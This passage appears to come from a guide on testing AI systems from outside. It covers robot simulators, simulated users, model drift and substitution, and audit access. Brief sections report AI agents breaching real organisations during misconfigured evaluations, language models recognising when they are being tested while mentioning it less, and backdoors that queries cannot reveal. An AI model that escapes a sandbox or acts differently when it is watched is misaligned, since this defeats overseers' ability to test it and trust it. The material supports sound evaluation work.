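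To improve the match, Jain and colleagues first briefly trained the policies on simulated demonstrations, so that the rendered images would differ less from the policies' training data. This training didn't use the scenes or tasks in the test, but the policies were no longer exactly the ones a customer would receive. An outside tester usually can't retrain a finished product, so they should expect weaker agreement.

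Other reconstructed scenes also preserve rankings fairly well. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) found that simulated and real rankings agreed in eight of nine combinations of scene and task. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) adds soft objects, which ordinary physics engines handle badly, and also reports a strong correlation between simulated and real results.

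A tester can check the simulator's physics separately by replaying the same recorded movements on the robot and in the simulator, then comparing where the objects end up. The policy plays no part in this test, so any difference comes from the simulator or from ordinary variation between runs. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) shows this comparison for a two-armed robot packing a box. The results match closely, but the company is demonstrating its own product.

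### Robots in generated video

A video world model, like the one Waymo built for driving, generates a robot's next camera images from its planned movements, without needing a surface model or a physics engine. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) describe one that Google DeepMind built on its video generator Veo 2. They trained Veo further on robot recordings and had it generate the views of four cameras at once so that the views would agree.

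They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials, including those in later experiments. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones. But the simulated rates were too low throughout, so they were useful only for comparisons, like the best synthetic face sets.

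The team also changed the scenes with an image editor and reproduced the changes on a real table. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a new background would do more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would do the most. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success rates, but that covers one policy and only four kinds of change, so it could easily be partly luck.

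A video simulator can also stage scenes that would be too dangerous to try first on a real robot. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

The simulator is least reliable when the robot touches objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. *RoboWorld* (2026) also names contact as a key limitation of its video model. Whether a gripper holds a grape depends on friction, weight and perhaps a millimetre of position, and the picture shows none of these clearly. The physics engine in a reconstructed scene does calculate the forces, but someone has to supply realistic values for friction and weight.

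### Failures that turn into successes

A video model may show a failed grasp as successful because most of its training videos show successful grasps, and this can give testers false confidence. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this error by giving the video model Ctrl-World the movements from 240 attempts in a physics simulator. People who watched the generated videos counted 26 of the 144 failures as successes. The success rate in the videos was only 5.4 points higher than in the simulator, because the videos also showed 13 successes as failures. A tester who compared only the two success rates would have missed most of these 39 errors.

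Training on failures helps, but only partly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) classed the predicted videos of a released robot model as optimistic for 58% of 231 failed attempts. A repaired version reduced this to 45%, but was still optimistic for 82% of failures caused by a tilted wrist. *ProWorld* (2026) also trained its model on simulated failures and reports a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates for three policies on four tasks. If that figure pools all 12 combinations, part of the correlation may only reflect differences in task difficulty, as in the robot-arm tests described earlier.

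The most detailed comparison, *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives much lower figures. It tested seven video models with five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, with 50 attempts per policy and task. It calculated the correlation across policies within each task and then averaged over tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't raise it. The best model reached 0.60, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Rerunning the same attempts in the reference environment gave 0.94, so random variation explains little of the shortfall.

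The reference for these figures was a physics simulator, so they measure how well the video models imitate that simulator. A model trained on real videos may differ from the simulator because of its training. Three of the five policies were versions of the same policy trained on different amounts of data, which makes the five harder to tell apart than five unrelated policies.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the video models could predict when a small change in a scene would make a policy much worse. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95%), the models underestimated the drop in performance. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. A tester who used these models to find a policy's limits would conclude that it was far less sensitive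 to small changes than it is.

The person or program that judges the videos can also make errors. RoboWorld uses a vision-language model as the judge and found it more lenient than people. In some cases, a judge gave high scores to videos in which almost nothing changed. The tester should have people judge a sample of the same videos, including some in which the robot doesn't move.

### Simulated users and tools

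Some agents work entirely through text. A customer-service agent, for example, reads the customer's messages, looks up orders with software tools, and changes a booking or starts a refund. In a test of such an agent, the customer's messages and the tools' outputs are the synthetic stimuli.

τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, which might ask it to exchange a pair of shoes but keep the rest of the order. The agent talks to this simulated customer and uses tools connected to a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result and, where the task calls for it, checks that the agent gave the customer certain information.

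Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who each played a customer with the same instructions. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The 77.8% is the highest of many results, so it is probably partly due to luck, but the agent did succeed more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. With four models trained specially to imitate users, it succeeded in fewer than 63.6% of tasks. The researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

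Simulated users differ from people in ways that make the agent's work easier. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the user. About 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated users also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they want to return something. In a small experiment, a prompt that described how people behave made the simulated users more like people in some ways but less like them overall.

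The choice of simulated user can matter as much as the choice of agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that tested two agents, each with a different simulated user, could mistake the effect of the simulated users for a difference in the agents' quality.

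They also had people from four countries play customers on 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. For participants in the United States, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated result by an average of 15.1 points across the levels. With people, it succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

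The researchers sorted the tasks by five simulated runs each, which may explain part of the first gap. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and it would then seem easier with people even if the simulated users were perfect. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, although each level contained only three tasks.

The agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated users were also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. Testing with only one simulated user would not have shown this difference.

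Simulated users can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent alone was responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of those with people. Most failures with people began with the user, who had misunderstood something or followed the instructions only in part. An agent that asked a confirming question might prevent many of these failures, but doing so would improve its score less in tests with simulated users.

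The database check has its own errors. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task, the participants called 71% of the officially failed conversations successful and 33% of the officially successful ones failures or only partial successes. Some participants may have missed a wrong database entry because they couldn't see the database, so their judgement can't be treated as the correct answer. But a tester who reports only the database result leaves out much of what customers will complain about.

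A simulated user that passes checks for humanlike behaviour may still give the wrong success rate for the agent being tested. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that no simulator was best on every measure of agreement with people. The checks can also miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, accepting broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six of them, and all three missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but were designed with these faults in mind.

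The most practical remedy is to run all the tasks with simulated users and have people repeat a random sample of them. The tester can then correct the simulated success rate by comparing the two results for each repeated task, the same method used earlier to correct the pedestrian detector's failure rate with a few photographs.

Tool replies are easier to control than users, because an ordinary program can produce them from a database. Suppose an agent books trains, and the timetable tool returns the date as 06/07. The tester can repeat the task with "6 July" and change nothing else. If the agent books the right day only with "6 July", it misread 06/07. The tester can also return an error message, leave out the price or delay the reply. Using a language model to invent the replies is less reliable, because it may list a seat as free in one reply and taken in the next, and the agent would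 then fail because of a fault in the test.

To separate misunderstanding from poor planning, the tester can give the agent a complete and correct summary of what the customer wants. An agent that succeeds with the summary but fails in the conversation probably misunderstood the customer or didn't ask for a missing detail.

### Keeping the simulated world closed

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack by its agents on a real company's systems. Testers must therefore check that a simulated world is isolated before they let an agent into it. A simple check is to run a script in the agent's place that tries to reach outside addresses through every tool the agent will have. The simulated world should also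 contain only invented passwords and accounts, so that a leak gives the agent no access to real ones. Testers should repeat the check after every change to the tools or the network, and record outgoing connections during the test.

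## What cannot be learned from outside

An outside tester sees only the inputs and outputs of one system during one period. The results can't show what the system does with inputs nobody tried, whether customers will get the same system next month, whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, or what inside it causes a failure.

### Failures that no test triggered

Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. A tester can try almost none of them, so a clean record can't rule out a failure that occurs only under rare conditions. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black box unless the tester adds assumptions.

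For most uses, the customer needs only the bound on the failure rate that random sampling gives, which holds if the test scenes resemble those in use. But a rare failure can still matter in a large fleet. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in front of one kind of mirrored bus shelter, which appears in one scene in a million. A random sample of 3,000 scenes has a 0.3% chance of including such a scene, but a fleet of 10,000 cars that each pass 100 pedestrians a day will meet one about once a day.

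Sampling gives much less protection against a planted failure, or backdoor. Suppose someone has tampered with the detector's training so that it ignores anyone standing next to a certain printed pattern. The pattern doesn't occur on ordinary streets, so the measured failure rate is correct until someone puts the pattern up. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant failures that queries can't feasibly reveal. In some settings, even a complete description of the model doesn't reveal them. The better defence is to control who can alter the training data and the software, but an outsider can't check whether those controls are in place.

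### A service that changes after the test

In *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues repeatedly sent the same photographs to the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. One service, which they don't name, changed its top label for 16% of 1,650 private photographs and 6% of 5,000 public ones. Developers who used the service had no way to see that it had changed.

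An update can also introduce errors while raising the overall score. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested commercial services for images, speech and text between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed for more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and data set. The performance of Google's image service fell 1% on one set of photographs and rose 3.7% on another. IBM's speech service became 4 percentage points more accurate at recognising spoken digits, but 20.6% of its answers changed. The share of answers corrected must exceed the share of new errors by 4 points, and the two together can't exceed 20.6%, so up to 8.3% of the recordings could have gone from right to wrong.

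Some providers let customers request a fixed version of a model, but this doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, using the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired by the second and one was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still had the same dated name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was in the first round. However, the first round didn't record which model the service reported using, so matching the model across the two rounds relies on the program that sent the requests.

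Facchini also reports that Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. The dot-counting scores given earlier for Gemini 3.7 Flash may therefore not apply to the model customers get when they request it by name after that date. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than promised. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which is longer than any of the promised notice periods.

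When a car that uses stored maps stops at a half-hidden stop sign, it may have taken the sign's position from its map, and it may fail to stop if the next map leaves the sign out. To test the camera, the tester can put up a sign on a closed track where the map shows none.

### Repeated reference inputs

A tester can detect many changes by sending the same inputs regularly and comparing the outputs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did this hourly for more than four months with 189 language-model services (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from consecutive days. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public and none in the 19 OpenAI services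 they tracked.

The services averaged 0.86 suspected changes each per year. If changes came at random at this rate, a service would have a 58% chance of changing at least once in the year after an audit. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software around the old one. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

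For a pedestrian detector, the reference set could be 200 images. If an update changes the result on 1% of all images, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 results will change. Scenes near the detector's limit are more sensitive to such updates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies the same principle to language models by finding inputs on the border between two answers, and reports tests on 131 services.

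The tester also needs to know how much the outputs vary when the system has not been updated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave different answers on 2.8% of repeats in one case and 7.0% in another. If 3% of the detector's outputs normally vary, the outputs for ten or more of 200 images will differ by chance about 8% of the time.

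One overall score can miss a change that affects only some inputs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one part of a fixed model's bias halved within about two months while another stayed the same. The model also began to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. The study recommends recording dates and reference results as well as the model's name. Facchini goes further, proposing that providers attach a version record to every response. This would help with announced changes, but a customer would still have to trust the record.

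### Another model behind the same name

A provider may also send some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians, but the provider passes a tenth of the images to a substitute that misses 12%. The service then misses 3% overall. In 200 images, the tester should expect six misses instead of four, a difference too small to reveal the substitute. The 3% rate is still right for customers who get the same mixture, but not if the provider uses the substitute only at busy times or for some customers, so the tester should send images at different hours and from ordinary accounts.

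*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether answers from the service and answers from a trusted copy of the model could plausibly come from the same distribution. The test requires a trusted copy, which an outsider seldom has for a closed product.

Honest providers can also fail checks for model substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that ordinary settings, such as a default instruction or a limit on repetition, alter the text a model produces. *AgentProv* (2026) found that instructions added by providers caused text-based checks to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. *AgentProv* compares the agents' tool choices instead.

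The risk is greater when a tester buys access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models and examined 24 access points from three of them. Some of these access points returned answers typical of a model other than the one advertised. A tester who runs a safety test through such a service may be testing the wrong model.

### Systems that recognise a test

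Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving two Volkswagens with measuring equipment on board. They also drove a BMW, which generally met the limit, so road driving alone was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

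Language models can recognise tests without anyone having written a rule for it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts of safety tests and often identified their exact purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two later models:

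| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned being tested without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

The newer model recognised tests more often but mentioned them less, so a tester who only searched its answers for mentions of testing would get the trend backwards. Asking the model whether it is being tested may also prompt suspicion. To interpret the 45.5%, a tester would need to know how often the model calls an ordinary conversation a test, because a model that always answered "test" would score 100%.

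Recognising a test doesn't by itself change what a model does. These figures also come from language models, so they don't show that a pedestrian detector does anything similar. The risk is more immediate for agents, which can read file names, dates and messages from invented customers, any of which may reveal a test.

### Deliberate differences and accidental ones

A system may behave differently in a test because it responds to signs of a test, or because artificial inputs happen to be easier or harder for it. To tell these apart, a tester can vary the signs and the images separately. Suppose the tester sends matching photographs and renderings, some from an ordinary account and some from an account called "safety-evaluation". Three detectors might give these miss rates:

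| Detector | Photographs, ordinary account | Photographs, test account | Renderings, ordinary account | Renderings, test account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| B | 8% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 2% | 2% |

Detector A is sensitive to rendering. Detector B responds to the account name, which has nothing to do with finding pedestrians, so the tester has good evidence that the service treats tests differently. Detector C's result is ambiguous because the renderings may be easier, or the service may use their unusual look to recognise a test.

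For detector C, the tester can add harmless traces of the renderer, such as its file format or noise pattern, to photographs. If the detector then misses fewer pedestrians, though they are no easier to see, it is probably responding to the traces. That doesn't show intent, because the detector may have learned the association by accident. Evidence of intent has to come from code, internal messages or an admission, as it did with Volkswagen.

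Researchers with access to a model's internals can check more directly whether it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found this internal distinction in all of them. The study treats this separately from whether a model mentions the test and whether the distinction affects its answers. Only an effect on the answers would make the test results misleading.

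An outsider's best precaution is to make the test look like normal use, with an unmodified car on a real road or a customer account that also sends ordinary requests. Reference images also need to look like ordinary inputs, because a provider that recognises them could keep returning the old answers for those images alone after changing the system.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues build their argument on five weaknesses of black-box tests:

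1. The inputs are too numerous to try, so testers rely on their own ideas of what is relevant and miss unusual failures.
2. Testers can't examine the parts of a system separately. A filter may block a harmful answer that the model behind it would give.
3. The choice of inputs can mislead, and a maker that knows the test can fix the answers to it without fixing the fault.
4. Explanations based on outputs are often unreliable, including those that language models give for their own decisions.
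5. The results offer little help with repairs. Makers can train on the failures, but this may leave the underlying fault in place.

Casper and colleagues write that auditors with access to a model's weights can search for failures more efficiently, examine what the model represents internally, and retrain it to see whether unwanted abilities return. With documents and training data, they can trace a fault to a decision by the maker. The paper concludes that audits need this access when the stakes call for close scrutiny, and that auditors should always state what access they had.

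Controlled synthetic inputs can show that a dark coat makes a detector miss a person, but not whether the reason is a lack of dark coats in the training data, a filter, or a badly chosen threshold. The reason matters most to the engineers who have to repair the detector. A customer deciding whether to buy it may only need to know that dark coats cause misses.

White-box access doesn't fully solve the problem of untested inputs either. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If auditors could find no trace of a user's politics in the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of clean answers. But they call these methods imperfect and say that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. And if some backdoors can go undetected even by someone with the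 full model, access to the weights alone can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

### The case for outside tests

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Training data and design documents don't determine what a finished system does, because the same data and training method can produce models that behave differently. Querying the finished system provides direct evidence of its behaviour without exposing code or private data, and one test can compare systems with entirely different designs. A laboratory can give five makers' detectors the same 3,000 scenes, whereas inspecting their internals would need a different method for each.

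An outside tester can work without the maker's cooperation or money. This makes it easier to publish an unfavourable result, and it prevents the maker from preparing a special version for the test.

Cen and Alur go too far when they say that query results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice. The evidence on drift, substitution and test recognition shows how they can differ. Otherwise the two positions are largely compatible, because Cen and Alur present black-box access as a minimum. They accept that it can't reveal a maker's intentions or whether its engineers followed good practice, and that some audits need more access.

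### Legal and practical barriers

Even black-box access can be hard to get. A provider's terms may forbid automated requests, invented accounts or publishing the results. The provider can also close testers' accounts, which may be a risk for researchers who imitate users to study a website. Laws also limit what auditors can demand. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, while the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers special access to data and systems.

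Laws may also restrict the use of synthetic inputs. New York City's rules require bias audits of hiring tools to rely on data from real use unless there is too little for a statistically significant result. Auditors may then use test data, including synthetic inputs, but must explain how they obtained it.

Cost is a smaller barrier for images. Chen and colleagues report that in 2022 Microsoft charged $10 and Google charged $15 to label 10,000 images. At Google's price, 3,000 tests cost $4.50, and the 5.4 million random tests in the earlier fog example would cost $8,100. But at one image a second, the 5.4 million tests would take two months, and the service might change during that time.

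Many services also withhold the raw outputs that make tests more efficient. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. During their study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 output tokens, which made the researchers' one-token check more expensive.

### Access between outside and full inspection

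Makers can provide more evidence without giving away the weights, most simply by sharing a log. With a time-stamped list of the objects the Mazda detected in the insurers' night tests, the testers could have seen whether the car missed the dummy with reflective strips or detected it and didn't brake.

Casper and colleagues describe a research interface that runs an auditor's program on the maker's computers and returns only the results. The auditor could compute gradients or retrain a copy without downloading the model. In another version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

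Auditors can also work in a secure room on the maker's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, like those for financial auditors, can reduce the risk of leaks and favouritism.

All these arrangements depend partly on the maker, which might supply an incomplete log or a different version of the system. An auditor can check by sending the same secret reference images to the system on the premises and to one bought anonymously. If their outputs differ by more than the normal variation between repeats, the maker has to explain why before the inspection can count as evidence about the product on sale.
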